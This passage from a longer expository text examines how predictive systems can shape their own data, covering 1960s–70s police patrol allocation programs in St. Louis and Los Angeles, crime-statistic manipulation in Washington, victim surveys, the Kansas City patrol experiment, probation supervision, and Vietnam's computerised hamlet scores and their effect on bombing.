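The call forecasts were accurate. For the three weeks from 6 March 1967, the program predicted 2,671 calls in the Ninth District, and there were 2,624. Over the 42 four-hour blocks of the week, the predictions accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in calls and 73 per cent of the variation in minutes of work. The cars assigned to calls handled 93.4 per cent of them over 18 weeks, and preventive cars took the rest. Crowther thought this was probably the project's most important result, because the department got about the level of service it had planned for.

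The crime maps also predicted fairly well. In three trials, the correlation between an area's crimes in 21 days and its crimes in the next nine was between 0.73 and 0.78. Six or seven of the ten worst areas on each map were also among the ten worst in the following nine days. But areas with a lot of crime tend to stay that way with or without a map, so these figures are not evidence for or against a feedback loop.

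Awkwardly for the project, index crimes rose by 10.6 per cent in the test district and fell by 8.4 per cent in the control district. By a standard statistical test, the difference was far too large to be due to chance.

Crowther then ran the same comparison between the two districts on four earlier pairs of half-years, from 1962 on, when neither had the new system. Any evaluator of a deployed system could copy this check. If the Seventh District were a good control, about two of the 39 tests should have been significant by chance, but eleven were. The two districts had often diverged before, so their divergence in 1967 was weak evidence that the new patrols had made crime worse. The rest of the city was a somewhat better control, with eight significant results out of 40.

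Thefts of goods worth more than $50 made up about half of the increase in the Ninth District. They rose from 279 to 390 there and fell from 224 to 165 in the Seventh. Smaller thefts, which the index leaves out, rose from 1,987 to 2,593 in the Ninth and fell from 1,900 to 1,709 in the Seventh. Murder, rape, assault, robbery, burglary and car theft showed no significant relative change. Victims often do not bother to report small thefts, so better service may have led more of them to call. More thefts may also have happened, and the police records cannot separate the two.

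The Governmental Research Institute, a local body that worked with the designers' own firm to evaluate the project, warned against expecting better allocation to reduce crime automatically. It also argued that the rise in crime made the new techniques even more important. By that reasoning, a fall in crime would have supported the system and a rise showed that the city needed more of it, so no result could have counted against it. An auditor should ask a system's owners before the trial which result would lead them to drop it.

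### Los Angeles and the evidence that officers produced

IBM called its version of the St. Louis package LEMRAS, the Law Enforcement Manpower Resource Allocation System. In 1967 IBM offered the Los Angeles police a free trial. The department chose its Van Nuys division, in the San Fernando Valley, and the system began operating there in March 1969. As in St. Louis, some cars answered calls and others, called crime repression units, did preventive patrol.

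The department's planners evaluated the trial twice. Colton gives the results of the second evaluation, which compared June 1969 with June 1968. They look very different depending on who produced the record:

| Record | Change in Van Nuys |
|---|---|
| Calls for service | −10% |
| Felony arrests after radio calls | −5% |
| Misdemeanour arrests after radio calls | −13% |
| Incidents officers observed | +51% |
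| Field interviews | +39% |
| Felony arrests after officers' observations | +132% |
| Misdemeanour arrests after officers' observations | +144% |

Every measure that started with a resident's call fell, while those that started with an officer rose. This pattern would be expected if the department had freed officers from calls and told them to look for crime, so it is weak evidence about whether there was less crime to find. The planners nevertheless concluded that LEMRAS had improved the division's ability to repress crime.

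The first evaluation had included a measure that depended less on patrol officers. Between the spring of 1968 and the spring of 1969, recorded serious crime fell by 2.3 per cent in Van Nuys and by 2.0 per cent in the rest of the valley, which did not have LEMRAS. It rose by 3.4 per cent in the city as a whole. The police department compiled these figures, so they are not independent, but victims probably had more influence on them than on counts of field interviews.

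The planners also reported that the forecasts were about 95 per cent accurate. They calculated that figure from eight weeks of calls totalled by day of the week, so errors on individual days could cancel out. A commander deciding how many cars to send out on a particular Tuesday evening needs the error for that evening, which could have been much larger.

The department used the second evaluation to seek funds to extend LEMRAS to the other four valley divisions and, when the city council refused in July 1970, to apply for a state-administered federal grant of $304,489 to cover all 17 divisions. It was judging the system by the activity of the officers the system was meant to direct, which is circular validation. But the evaluations don't show that the system did direct them. Colton points out that neither evaluation recorded how far Van Nuys had followed the computer's recommendations. Pressure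 from supervisors to make more arrests could have produced the same figures.

The department then switched to the Basic Car Plan, in which more calls waited for the beat's own car, and the model's advice on deployment became less useful. The department ended up using the package to report past workload. Its forecasts could then no longer affect later records by changing patrols, but its reports could still influence how the department judged itself.

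### Counting arrests together with offences

The Los Angeles police also tried patrolling by helicopter, and engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, a NASA research centre, had to estimate what crime would have been without the helicopters. In *Crime Prediction Modeling* (Chamberlain, 1971), they projected eight years of quarterly police figures into 1969, when helicopters patrolled two of the 17 divisions. They made separate forecasts for 27 types of offence and arrest in 24 areas, a total of 648 series. They chose a method for each series by fitting 54 variants to the first six years of data and comparing their errors over the next two.

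This is a useful check on a feedback loop because the forecasts used only data from before the helicopters. An agency can do the same by freezing a copy of its model on the day it goes into service and comparing later results with the copy's forecasts. The method cannot separate the effect of the new system from other changes in the city, so it works best alongside a comparison area.

The engineers also found that the department had moved its division boundaries several times. They recalculated the division totals along the current boundaries, using figures for about 600 small reporting districts. Without that step, a boundary change could look like a sudden rise in crime in one division and a fall in the neighboring one.

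Chamberlain treated arrests and offences as linked. If helicopters deterred crime, there would be fewer offences and probably fewer arrests. If they made arrests more effective, offences might fall later because people who commit many crimes would be in custody. A change in arrests alone is hard to interpret, so Chamberlain developed a statistical test that uses both measures.

This pairing would have helped in Van Nuys. A rise in arrests with no change in victims' reports suggests that officers are looking harder, while a fall in both is more consistent with deterrence. The comparison works only where the two series come from different people. The laboratory's list had both offences and arrests for burglary and robbery, but only arrests for narcotics. Drug offences seldom have a victim who calls the police, so more patrols or more drug dealing can produce the same rise in arrests.

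### How many departments used these tools

Police departments adopted computers more slowly than they had expected. Colton (1974), in *Computers and the Police Revisited*, surveyed departments in cities of more than 50,000 people and found that 56 per cent used a computer, up from 44 per cent in comparable cities in 1971. This 12-point increase was half what the departments had predicted.

Those figures cover every use of a computer, from payrolls to parking tickets. The share of departments that used a computer to allocate patrols must have been smaller, and the share that followed its recommendations smaller still. In 1977 Colton described the results of the more ambitious uses, including patrol allocation, as somewhat disappointing. The St. Louis department extended its system to the whole city and later gave it less emphasis.

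Boston's experience shows how a patrol system's own performance figures can be inaccurate. In the early 1970s, about 200 calls in every eight-hour shift went unanswered, largely because no car was free. Consultants redistributed the patrols and reported that the share of time with no car available had fallen from 25 per cent to 5.9 per cent. New cars and faster repairs accounted for part of the drop. The consultants also found that some districts put out the planned number of cars at the start of a shift and then released several to court or other duties, while the availability sheet still showed the higher number.

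This is a documented reporting effect. The daily report began to list each car that had left the street, with the time it went off the air, which partly controlled the practice. In any system that compares planned resources with results, an investigator can look for the same problem by checking whether the log records what people did or only what they had scheduled.

### The Police Beat Algorithm

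Charlton McIlwain, a scholar of race and technology who wrote *Black Software* (2019), has argued that a "Police Beat Algorithm" of the 1960s was self-fulfilling. In this account, the police already watched Black neighbourhoods more closely than white ones, so their files recorded more crime there. A program that used the files to plan patrols would send more officers to those neighbourhoods, and the officers' new records would seem to confirm the plan.

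McIlwain associates the algorithm with Saul Gass, an operations researcher at IBM. In 1968 Gass published a method for dividing police districts into compact beats with roughly equal workloads, which he adapted from a procedure for drawing electoral districts. Equalizing workloads makes beats smaller where the recorded workload is heavy, and each beat gets its own car, so patrols are denser there. The loop McIlwain describes is therefore possible. Its strength would depend on how much of the recorded workload came from officers' own discoveries rather than residents' calls.

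The systems that St. Louis and Los Angeles put into operation came from Shumate and Crowther, and they mainly forecast the work that residents' calls created. IBM's role in selling LEMRAS makes these systems easy to confuse with Gass's method, but evidence about either can't be applied to the other. The publication of Gass's method also does not show that a police department used it.

To document McIlwain's loop, a historian would need to find a department that adopted beats from the algorithm and kept a record of the old ones. Counts of discovered and reported incidents in each neighbourhood, before and after, would show whether the new beats had changed the files. The historian would also need evidence that the program was run again on those files. In Van Nuys, arrests from officers' observations more than doubled, which hints at such a change. But the department used those arrests to defend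 the system, and the evaluations don't show that the arrests went into the next forecast.

Biased files would have made the program unfair from its first run, so the argument about racial bias does not depend on the feedback loop. Cleaning up the starting data would address this bias, while breaking the loop would only stop it from getting worse or coming back.

### Place-based prediction since the 2010s

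Computer forecasts of where crime will happen became popular again in the 2010s. PredPol, a company that grew out of research with the Los Angeles police, marked small squares on a map for officers to visit during each shift. It said its program used only the type, place and time of reported crimes, and left out arrests and drug offences. This limits selective observation for the same reason as in St. Louis, but it does not correct for differences in how readily people report crime.

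In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. It would have directed police at Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, even though survey-based estimates suggested that drug use was spread much more evenly. This was a simulation, and the company said it did not use drug records, so the result is evidence about the effect of using those records, not about PredPol's customers.

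In 2018, Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasek and George Mohler reported a field experiment in Los Angeles that randomly alternated between squares picked by the algorithm and squares picked by police analysts. The racial make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the two. But the analysts had also worked from police records, so the experiment could not detect a bias that both methods shared.

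The Los Angeles police inspector general reviewed the programme in 2019 and could not establish whether it reduced crime, partly because the data on officers' time in the squares were unreliable. Colton had found the same gap in the Van Nuys evaluations half a century earlier. The department stopped using PredPol in 2020 and gave cost as the reason.

In 2021 the news organisations The Markup and Gizmodo analysed millions of PredPol predictions and found that the software more often predicted crime in neighbourhoods with more Black, Latino and poorer residents. The analysis could not show what officers did in response. In 2023 The Markup checked 23,631 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than 1 in 200 matched a crime that the police later recorded. PredPol's maker, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of that year, and SoundThinking, which sells its own patrol-planning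 software, took over parts of the business.

Police forces still use the method. Amnesty International UK reported in 2025 that 32 British forces had used place-based prediction. A European Union ban that took effect in February 2025 covers predictions that a particular person will commit a crime, if they are based solely on profiling or personality traits. It does not cover forecasts about places. In August 2025 the British government announced plans for a crime-prediction map of England and Wales by 2030. The map would combine police, council and social-service data, including information on known offenders, so it would mix reports from the public with records that officials create themselves.

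## Measuring crime and violations without official records

Tracing each record to the person who made it shows which figures a system may have shaped. Finding out how far those figures are from what happened requires a second measurement. American researchers in the 1960s and 1970s obtained one by interviewing victims and by running experiments that changed how closely officials watched people. When they had only the official figures, they looked for patterns in them that honest recording was unlikely to produce.

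### Thefts just under $50

*Getting the Crime Rate Down* (Seidman and Couzens, 1974) describes the steps that produce a crime statistic. An event happens, someone notices it, and that person tells the police. The police decide whether it was a crime and how to describe it, and a supervisor may revise the description. The department then assigns it to one of the FBI's categories and publishes the total. Ideally, the total would change only when the number of events changed, but it can also change when any later step changes.

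The weak point in Washington, D.C.'s crime figures was the value police assigned to stolen goods. The FBI's Crime Index, the figure that newspapers quoted, counted seven kinds of offence and included theft only if the goods were worth $50 or more. If an officer valued a stolen radio at $49, the Index didn't count the theft, and nobody could check the valuation because the radio was gone.

Washington's police had reason to want a lower Index. During his 1968 presidential campaign, Richard Nixon had proposed making the city a model for fighting crime, and the force grew from 2,958 officers in mid-1968 to 5,100 in September 1970. Jerry Wilson, who became chief in August 1969, reportedly threatened to replace commanders who could not reduce crime. Recorded Index crimes fell from 62,229 in 1969 to 59,311 in 1970. They fell again from 30,999 in the first half of 1970 to 25,876 in the first half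 of 1971.

Patrick Collins, a newspaper reporter, then found thefts that the police had valued at about $49 although insurers had paid the victims several hundred dollars more. The police replied that valuing missing property had always been inexact. That could reasonably explain a handful of cases, so Seidman and Couzens asked whether the errors had become more common.

They compared the number of thefts under $50 with the number worth $50 or more. Thieves have no reason to care about the $50 line, so the two counts should rise and fall together, and inflation should slowly push more thefts over it. Both patterns roughly held in other large cities, and in Washington until 1969. In 1970 the share of Washington's thefts worth $50 or more dropped sharply.

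Before Wilson took over, a month with 100 more large thefts typically had about 124 more small ones. Afterwards it had only about 31 more, and the two counts were barely related. A month with 785 recorded large thefts, the average for 1970, would have had about 1,400 small thefts under the earlier relationship and about 1,820 under the later one. The shift was far too large to be chance according to a standard test, but Seidman and Couzens admitted that the errors in neighbouring months were correlated, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

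The police had another explanation. Station houses used to enter petty thefts, especially those of $5 or less, in a complaint book that never reached the central records. Wilson ordered an end to the books in November 1969, which would have raised the number of small thefts on file even without any undervaluing. Seidman and Couzens removed all thefts under $5 and found almost the same pattern, although the break may have come somewhat later.

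Accountants from Ernst & Ernst later audited the department. They sampled thefts that the police had valued at between $35 and $65, estimated the true values, and found 74 errors. Of these, 64 made the theft look less serious and nine made it look more serious.

| Year ending in June | Sampled thefts that police valued below $50 | Share below $50 after the auditors' corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 41% | 32% |
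| 1971 | 54% | 48% |
| 1972 | 64% | 43% |

The audit confirms that officers undervalued goods, but it can't show that they began to do so under Wilson, because it covers only one month before he became chief. The number of errors found jumped in the last year partly because police forms had begun to give the victim's valuation beside the officer's, so the auditors could find mistakes that they would have missed before.

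Seidman and Couzens concluded that undervaluing stolen goods caused at least part of the fall in recorded crime. They also suspected that officers had downgraded some burglaries, since recorded burglaries kept moving in step with large thefts after August 1969. The evidence for downgrading is much weaker, because a real fall in both crimes would produce the same pattern. Their test was inconclusive for robbery.

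This reporting effect is well supported. The police were judged by the crime figures (Wilson told a news conference that he would probably lose his job if crime did not fall), and the figures changed in their favor. But it is unclear how the pressure reached the officers who filled in the forms. The *Washington Post* interviewed officers and concluded that headquarters had issued no orders to manipulate the statistics.

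In Baltimore, by contrast, at least half a dozen patrolmen and a detective sergeant told a newspaper that they had received orders to downgrade certain reports. Seidman and Couzens found the same odd pattern in Baltimore's thefts, and at some point in the figures for five of 27 other cities. They could not rule out undervaluing in the other 22, because their method misses any that stays constant throughout the period, and any change that affects large and small thefts equally. It also misses events that officers never record. The *Post* found that Washington police filed no written report on almost 40 per cent of calls about major crimes.

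### Asking the victims

When a police department starts recording crimes honestly, it can appear to have a crime wave. Philadelphia's count of major crimes rose from 16,773 in 1951 to 28,560 in 1953, after a new police commissioner discovered the department's years of faked records and set up a central reporting system. Measuring whether crime itself has changed requires a count that does not come from the police.

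The President's Commission on Law Enforcement and Administration of Justice, which Lyndon Johnson set up in 1965, sponsored the first large surveys of crime victims. In the national survey, the National Opinion Research Center in Chicago asked members of about 10,000 households what crimes they had suffered in the past year. Other teams surveyed parts of Washington, Boston and Chicago. The table shows the national results as yearly crimes per 100,000 people, next to the police rates for crimes against individuals.

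| Crime | Victim survey | Police records |
|---|---|---|
| Rape | 43 | 12 |
| Robbery | 94 | 61 |
| Aggravated assault | 218 | 107 |
| Burglary | 949 | 300 |
| Theft of $50 or more | 607 | 267 |
| Vehicle theft | 206 | 226 |

Roughly two-thirds of the burglaries and a third of the robberies were missing from the police figures. Vehicle theft was the exception, presumably because owners need a police report to claim insurance.

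The evidence for the burglary gap is strong, but the evidence for the robbery gap is weaker. Measuring rare crimes takes very large samples, and these households contained only about 33,000 people, so the robbery rate of 94 per 100,000 is based on about 31 robberies. Chance alone could easily have made that count as low as 20 or as high as 42, and 20 robberies would give a rate of about 61, the same as the police figure.

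The Census Bureau began a much larger survey in 1972, the National Crime Survey, which covered about 60,000 households. Interviewers returned to each address every six months for three years and questioned everyone aged 12 or over. People often remember an old burglary as a recent one, so the bureau used the first interview only to identify earlier crimes. If someone described the same burglary again at the second interview, the interviewer could leave it out. In the survey's early years, victims said they had reported only about a third of the crimes they described to the police.

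Most crimes go unreported, so a modest change in reporting can hide a real change in crime. Richard Larson and Michael Cahn warned of this in the National Institute of Justice's *Synthesizing and Extending the Results of Police Patrol Studies* (1985). Suppose a district has 1,000 burglaries a year and victims report a third of them, so the police record 333. Better patrols cut burglaries to 900, but they also win residents' trust, and victims now report 40 per cent. The police then record 360 burglaries, an 8 per cent rise, even though burglary has fallen by 10 per cent. Something like this may have happened with the small thefts in St. Louis's Ninth District in 1967, and a survey before and after the trial could have shown whether it did.

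Victim surveys also miss some crimes, including murders and offences with no victim to interview, such as drug dealing. To test how well surveys capture other crimes, Census Bureau interviewers in San Jose, California, visited people whom police files listed as recent victims, without telling them why they had been chosen. About three-quarters mentioned the crime. Nine in ten burglary victims did so, but only about half of assault victims did, and only 22 per cent when the attacker was a relative. Surveys are therefore a poor guide to violence within families. But their errors have different causes from the errors in police records, because the police don't choose which households are surveyed and the choice doesn't depend on where they patrol.

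### The Kansas City patrol experiment

A survey can show that crime has changed, but not whether patrol caused the change. The police department of Kansas City, Missouri, tried to find out by varying its patrols for a year. It had been looking for ways to free officers' time for other problems, and some of its patrol officers had asked whether routine patrol achieved anything. *The Kansas City Preventive Patrol Experiment* (Kelling, Pate and colleagues, 1974) reports the results.

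The experiment covered 15 beats with about 148,000 residents. A computer sorted the beats into five groups of three, matched on crime, calls for service, ethnic composition, income and how often residents moved. Within each group, one beat got each level of patrol:

- In "reactive" beats, cars entered only to answer calls. Between calls, the officers patrolled the edge of the beat or a neighbouring proactive beat.
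- "Control" beats kept the usual one car each.
- "Proactive" beats got two to three times the usual patrol.

Kelling and colleagues described the division as random, but the layout also kept reactive beats from clustering together, so chance did not decide everything.

The first attempt, which began in July 1972, failed. Within a month the department was short of officers, some officers were breaking the rules, and those in the reactive beats were bored. The chief suspended the experiment, added staff and training, and restarted it on 1 October for a full year.

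Interviewers questioned 1,200 households before the experiment and 1,189 after it, with about half interviewed both times. They also questioned 110 businesses. They asked respondents about crimes they had suffered, whether they had told the police, and their fear of crime. Kelling and colleagues used these answers alongside police records to compare the three kinds of beat in pairs.

| Measure | Comparisons | Statistically significant |
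|---|---|---|
| Crimes that residents and businesses described to interviewers | 69 | 0 |
| Crimes in police records | 51 | 1 |
| How often victims reported crimes to the police | 48 | 5 |
| Arrests | 27 | 0 |
| Residents' fear of crime | 60 | 5 |
| All measures, including others not listed here | 648 | 40 |

At the usual threshold, about 32 of the 648 results would be significant by chance alone, and the 40 that were significant pointed in no consistent direction. Kelling and colleagues concluded that changing routine patrol within the range they tested had no effect on crime, fear or satisfaction with the police. The row on reporting matters most for tracing feedback loops because it is a direct test of whether more patrols lead victims to report more, which police records alone can't provide. The results show no clear sign that they do.

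However, the experiment could have missed effects large enough to matter. Suppose 8 per cent of households suffer a burglary in a year and extra patrol cuts this to 6 per cent, a reduction of a quarter. With about 400 households in each kind of beat, a standard test would detect that difference only about one time in five. Police records had the same problem. Recorded street robberies in the reactive beats rose by 300 per cent on average, but this was less than one extra robbery a month and was not statistically significant.

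Larson, an operations researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raised a different objection in 1975. He argued that the three kinds of beat may not have differed much in visible police presence. Cars still drove into the reactive beats to answer calls, often enough to keep police presence there close to normal. The experiment had no independent measure of that presence. If Larson was right, even a strong effect would have looked weak. Suppose that removing all police would raise crime by 20 per cent, but calls kept three-quarters of the usual presence in the reactive beats. If crime responds in proportion, it would rise there by only 5 per cent.

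The experiment's observers found that about 60 per cent of an officer's time was free of calls, but officers spent much of it on paperwork, meals, errands and conversation. Driving around on police business took up about 14 per cent of their total time, or 68 minutes of an eight-hour shift, so removing or doubling it was a modest change.

Pate, Kelling and Brown (1975), in *A response to “what happened to patrol operations in Kansas City?”*, answered that visible patrol in the reactive beats had fallen markedly. Barbara Risman later applied Larson's formula, which estimates patrol presence from the miles cars drive in a shift, to the experiment's figures and also found that the reactive and proactive beats differed widely. Larson (1982) replied to Risman in *Critiquing Critiques*. Both sides argued from formulas because nobody had kept a reliable log of where the cars were.

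Both sides could also cite the residents' opinions as support. People in all three kinds of beat said they wanted more patrols, and their answers did not vary with the patrol level. Kelling and colleagues took this to mean that patrol levels do not affect satisfaction. The 1985 National Institute of Justice report, on which Larson was the lead researcher, took it as a sign that residents had never noticed a difference.

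Almost half a century later, Weisburd, Wilson and colleagues (2023), in *Does police patrol in large areas prevent crime?*, found the original police crime data and reanalysed them. They left out the disputed reactive beats, compared the proactive beats with the controls, and grouped crimes into broad categories to have enough cases to detect a change. The results suggested that extra patrol modestly reduced crime, although they called the findings "not unequivocal". These are police records, so if the extra officers also discovered or recorded more crime, the true reduction was larger than measured.

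Other studies support this finding. Weisburd, Petersen and colleagues pooled 17 of them, 15 from the United States, in *Can increasing preventive patrol in large geographic areas reduce crime?* The College of Policing, the professional body for the police in England and Wales, summarizes the result as an overall reduction in crime. The best current answer to Chaiken's question is that doubling a city's patrol cars would probably reduce crime a little. A patrol forecast can therefore have an outcome effect, but probably a weak one.

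### Closer supervision and technical violations

Probation officers supervise people sentenced to remain in the community, and parole officers supervise people released early from prison. Both can report two kinds of violation: new crimes and technical violations. A technical violation is a breach of the rules of supervision, such as missing an appointment or moving house without permission. Supervising officers discover most technical violations, so the number found depends heavily on how often they check.

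In 1964, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began the San Francisco Project to test how much supervision federal probationers and parolees needed. At first the project assigned them at random to different levels of supervision. Officers with "intensive" caseloads supervised about 25 people each, and those with "ideal" caseloads about 50. People under "minimum" supervision did little more than send in a written report each month.

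Later reviews of the project report that the minimum and ideal groups had almost identical violation rates. People in the intensive group got about 14 times as much attention as those in the minimum group, but they had no fewer violations, and their technical violations went up. Random assignment had made the groups similar at the start, so the most likely explanation is that officers saw more of what people did anyway, though tighter rules or friction with an officer they saw so often could also have caused some of the violations.

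In an invented example, two groups of 100 people behave in exactly the same way. In each, 60 people break a rule and 15 others are arrested for a new crime. Officers discover 20 per cent of the rule-breaking under light supervision and 60 per cent under close supervision:

| | Light supervision | Close supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Technical violations on file | 12 | 36 |
| New arrests | 15 | 15 |
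| Total violation rate | 27% | 51% |

An agency that looked only at the total in the bottom row would conclude that close supervision makes people worse, or that the people under it were more dangerous to begin with. If the agency had used a risk score to choose them, the total would seem to confirm the score, and using the total to update the score would complete the feedback loop. Separating the two kinds of violation prevents this mistake, as long as police make arrests without regard to how closely the probation office supervises people.

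A newer study by the Federal Judicial Center (2013), the research agency of the US federal courts, fits the same pattern. It compared people in programmes where judges take part in supervision with similar people outside them. Participants had closer supervision and more often had it revoked for technical violations, but police arrested them for crimes slightly less often. The center calls this a "look more, see more" finding. The lower arrest rate may mean that supervision helped, but it may also partly reflect the revocations, because people in custody have little opportunity to be arrested on the street.

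### Costs and blind spots

These designs differ greatly in price, and none of them covers every route by which a decision can change the data.

| Design | Main cost | Selective observation | Outcome effect | Reporting effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing counts on both sides of a cutoff | A few years of monthly records, and knowledge of changes in procedure | No | No | Yes, if it moves cases across the cutoff |
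| Victim survey beside police records | Thousands of interviews, repeated | Yes, for crimes with victims | Only with a comparison group | Yes, if it asks what victims reported |
| Varying patrols, with victim surveys | A year of controlled patrols, interviews and a log of the cars | Yes, for crimes with victims | Yes, if patrols really differ | Yes |
| Random assignment to levels of supervision | Years of follow-up, and officials who accept assignment by chance | Yes, mainly through technical violations | Only through offences that someone else discovers | Only with a separate check of officers' files |

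Researchers can compare the police count of crimes with a victim survey's count in each place. If the police count is a larger share of the survey's count in heavily patrolled places than elsewhere, the comparison reveals selective observation. It requires enough interviews in each place, and a national survey has far too few for a single police beat. An agency with a small budget could instead interview a random sample of people in two or three districts where the system's decisions differ most.

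Comparing counts around a cutoff takes so little work that it makes sense to try it first wherever a rule gives officials a reason to prefer one side. But the method works only while the cutoff exists. In January 1973 the FBI began to include all thefts in the Crime Index, whatever their value. Police no longer had a reason to record a theft's value as $49, and researchers could no longer use the comparison that had shown police were undervaluing thefts.

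## Estimating a loop from past decisions: hamlet scores and bombing in Vietnam

Researchers can also use a cutoff to learn what a decision caused. Washington's police could choose which side of the $50 line a theft fell on, but when nobody can choose, cases just above and just below a line should be nearly alike. Any later difference between them then probably comes from how officials treated them. More than forty years after the Vietnam War, economists applied this idea to its hamlet scores. They estimated how much a slightly lower score increased bombing, and how the bombing affected the security that the next score measured.

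### Grades from the district advisers

Belcher's *Sensing, Territory, Population* traces the Hamlet Evaluation System to October 1966, when Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, asked the Central Intelligence Agency for a computer-based way to measure progress in a war that had no front lines. From 1967, the American adviser in each district graded every hamlet in it once a month, from A for the most secure to E for the least. Hamlets controlled by the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents, had a separate category. Provincial staff reviewed the worksheets, and computers in Saigon compiled the results for more than 11,000 hamlets.

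Pool, Fowler and colleagues (1968), in *Hamlet Evaluation System Study*, tested these grades for the US Army. They questioned 40 district advisers, 22 of whom spoke no Vietnamese. Thirty named the Vietnamese district chief as a source. Advisers preferred to see hamlets for themselves, but where they went depended on security, which was what they were grading. Seven of the 11 who thought security was poor visited fewer than 60 per cent of their district's hamlets, compared with three of the 14 who considered their district highly secure. Grades for less secure districts therefore relied more on what other people had told the adviser.

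Vietnamese students also interviewed 543 residents and 66 officials in 106 hamlets. Analysts turned the answers into grades on the advisers' scale and calculated the correlation between these grades and the advisers' own. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of grades rose and fell together exactly, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated.

| Compared with the advisers' grades | All topics | Security | Development |
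|---|---|---|---|
| Hamlet chiefs' answers | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Analysts' own grades | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Residents' answers | 0.07 | – | – |

The advisers' and residents' overall grades were within one letter of each other in 69 per cent of hamlets, but chance alone would have produced 67 per cent. Agreement was better on security, but the hamlet chiefs were not an independent check on those grades because eighteen of the advisers had named village and hamlet chiefs as a source. Some of the agreement may therefore come from asking the same people twice. RAND's *Item Analysis of the HES (Hamlet Evaluation System)* found that two factors, security and development, accounted for about 95 per cent of the common variance in the ratings. Advisers would produce that pattern if they graded from a general impression, but it would also appear if conditions within each hamlet really did improve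 or worsen together.

Pool and colleagues called the system "basically sound" for following trends in districts and nationwide, but warned that it was not yet reliable enough for planning hamlet by hamlet. Yet in the same report they suggested that advisers could use it to pick priority areas for military operations. The interviewers had not worked in any hamlet graded E or held by the Viet Cong, because it was too dangerous, so the test left out the places where a military planner was most likely to act on the grade.

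*Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017) reports that two 1968 studies found that the grades did not always match actual conditions. The Army's study was probably one of them. The United States then hired a defence consulting firm to design a more objective grading system, and advisers began collecting data for it in July 1969.

### From 169 questions to one letter

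Under the revised system, advisers and their staff answered 169 questions about security, politics and the economy, most of them once a quarter. A mainframe computer then calculated the letter grade from their answers, where previously advisers had chosen it themselves. The program grouped most of the questions into 19 submodels on subjects such as enemy military activity, law enforcement, education and land ownership.

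Each submodel began with a flat prior, giving the hamlet a 20 per cent chance of belonging to each of the five classes from A to E. After each answer, it updated those chances using Bayes's rule, which multiplies the probability of each class by the probability of that answer for a hamlet in that class, then rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose the first answer is that nobody saw armed insurgents in the hamlet this quarter, and the second is that the hamlet chief sleeps at home.

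| Class | Points | Start | Chance of first answer | After first answer | Chance of second answer | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 20% | 90% | 39.1% | 90% | 63.8% |
| B | 4 | 20% | 70% | 30.4% | 50% | 27.6% |
| C | 3 | 20% | 40% | 17.4% | 20% | 6.3% |
| D | 2 | 20% | 20% | 8.7% | 10% | 1.6% |
| E | 1 | 20% | 10% | 4.3% | 10% | 0.8% |

For class A, the first step is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The products for all five classes add up to 0.46, so the probability of class A after the first answer is 0.18 ÷ 0.46, or 39.1 per cent. The program then averaged the points, weighting each class by its probability. In this example the average is 3.91 after the first answer and 4.52 after both. The program rounded the average to the nearest whole number, so this submodel gets a 5, or an A.

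Military officers supplied the chances in such a table. The designers sent them a survey, telling them they had "been selected to participate in the design of a Bayesian processor". The replies varied widely. The designers dropped any that were more than two standard deviations from the mean and averaged the rest. If the officers had put the chance of the second answer in a B hamlet at 60 per cent instead of 50, the score in the example would be 4.49, and the submodel would get a B.

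The program then combined the rounded scores, two or three at a time, until one letter grade remained. It averaged each pair and rounded down. Dell and Querubin give a simplified example with only two submodels, in which a difference of 0.01 in one submodel changes the hamlet's grade. Scores of 4.7 and 4.49 round to 5 and 4, which average 4.5, so the hamlet gets a 4, or a B. Scores of 4.7 and 4.5 both round to 5, so the hamlet gets an A.

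The only score military planners received for an individual hamlet was its overall letter. The computer never printed or saved the unrounded scores, so planners could not tell a B hamlet that had nearly earned an A from one that had nearly received a C.

### Hamlets on either side of a line

Corps commanders planned most air strikes in South Vietnam in advance, not in response to fresh intelligence, and had a quota of flights to assign. Dell and Querubin cite a declassified Air Force history from 1969 that lists hamlet security among the factors planners considered, along with enemy movements, the safety of friendly forces, the location of combat battalions and goals for the region.

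A simple comparison of bombed and unbombed hamlets would be a poor measure of bombing's effects, because planners chose places where the insurgents were already strong. Dell and Querubin instead compared hamlets whose scores fell just below a rounding threshold with hamlets whose scores fell just above it. They recovered the answers from computer tapes and the probability tables from uncatalogued papers at Fort McNair, an Army post in Washington. They used these to recalculate every unrounded score, and checked that rounding it gave the recorded grade. They then measured how far each hamlet was from the nearest point at which its overall letter grade would change, and used the first quarter in which it was close to such a point.

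On average, air or artillery fire hit populated areas near these hamlets in 28 per cent of the months in the following quarter. For hamlets just below a line, the share was 5.4 percentage points higher than for those just above. The increase was probably due to air strikes, because the grade had no detectable effect on where ground troops operated. The effect differed from line to line:

| Line | Share of hamlets near it | Monthly chance of being hit, just above | Just below |
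|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 35% | about 5% | 10% |
| B–C | 46% | about 25% | 30% |
| C–D | 16% | about 50% | about 50% |
| D–E | 3% | about 55% | nearly 75% |

Two checks support reading this as an effect of the grade. First, hamlets on the two sides of the line had come under fire equally often in the quarter before the score and in the quarter it covered. Second, during the 1969 pilot, the computer calculated scores but nobody sent them to planners. If hamlets just below a line differed in some hidden way that attracted bombs, they should have come under more fire that year too, but the estimated difference was −1.6 points, with a standard error of 1.9. Any agency can run the same check by calculating a new score for a few months before staff see it.

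### What the bombing did to security and government

Over the rest of the period up to the American withdrawal, the share of months in which hamlets were bombed was 4.4 percentage points higher just below a line than just above it. Dell and Querubin divided the gap in each later outcome by this gap in bombing, then multiplied the result by the average level of bombing, 26 per cent of months. For local guerrilla squads, the method implies a gap of about 4.5 points between hamlets just below and just above a line. Dividing by 4.4 and multiplying by 26 gives an effect of about 27 points.

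| Outcome | Average | Estimated effect of average bombing, compared with none |
|---|---|---|
| Village guerrilla squad active | 38% | +27 points |
| Viet Cong political organisation active | 25% | +25 points |
| Armed Viet Cong present in the hamlet | 19% | +15 points |
| Viet Cong attack on local forces, officials or civilians | 16% | +9 points |
| Local government collects taxes | 70% | −25 points |
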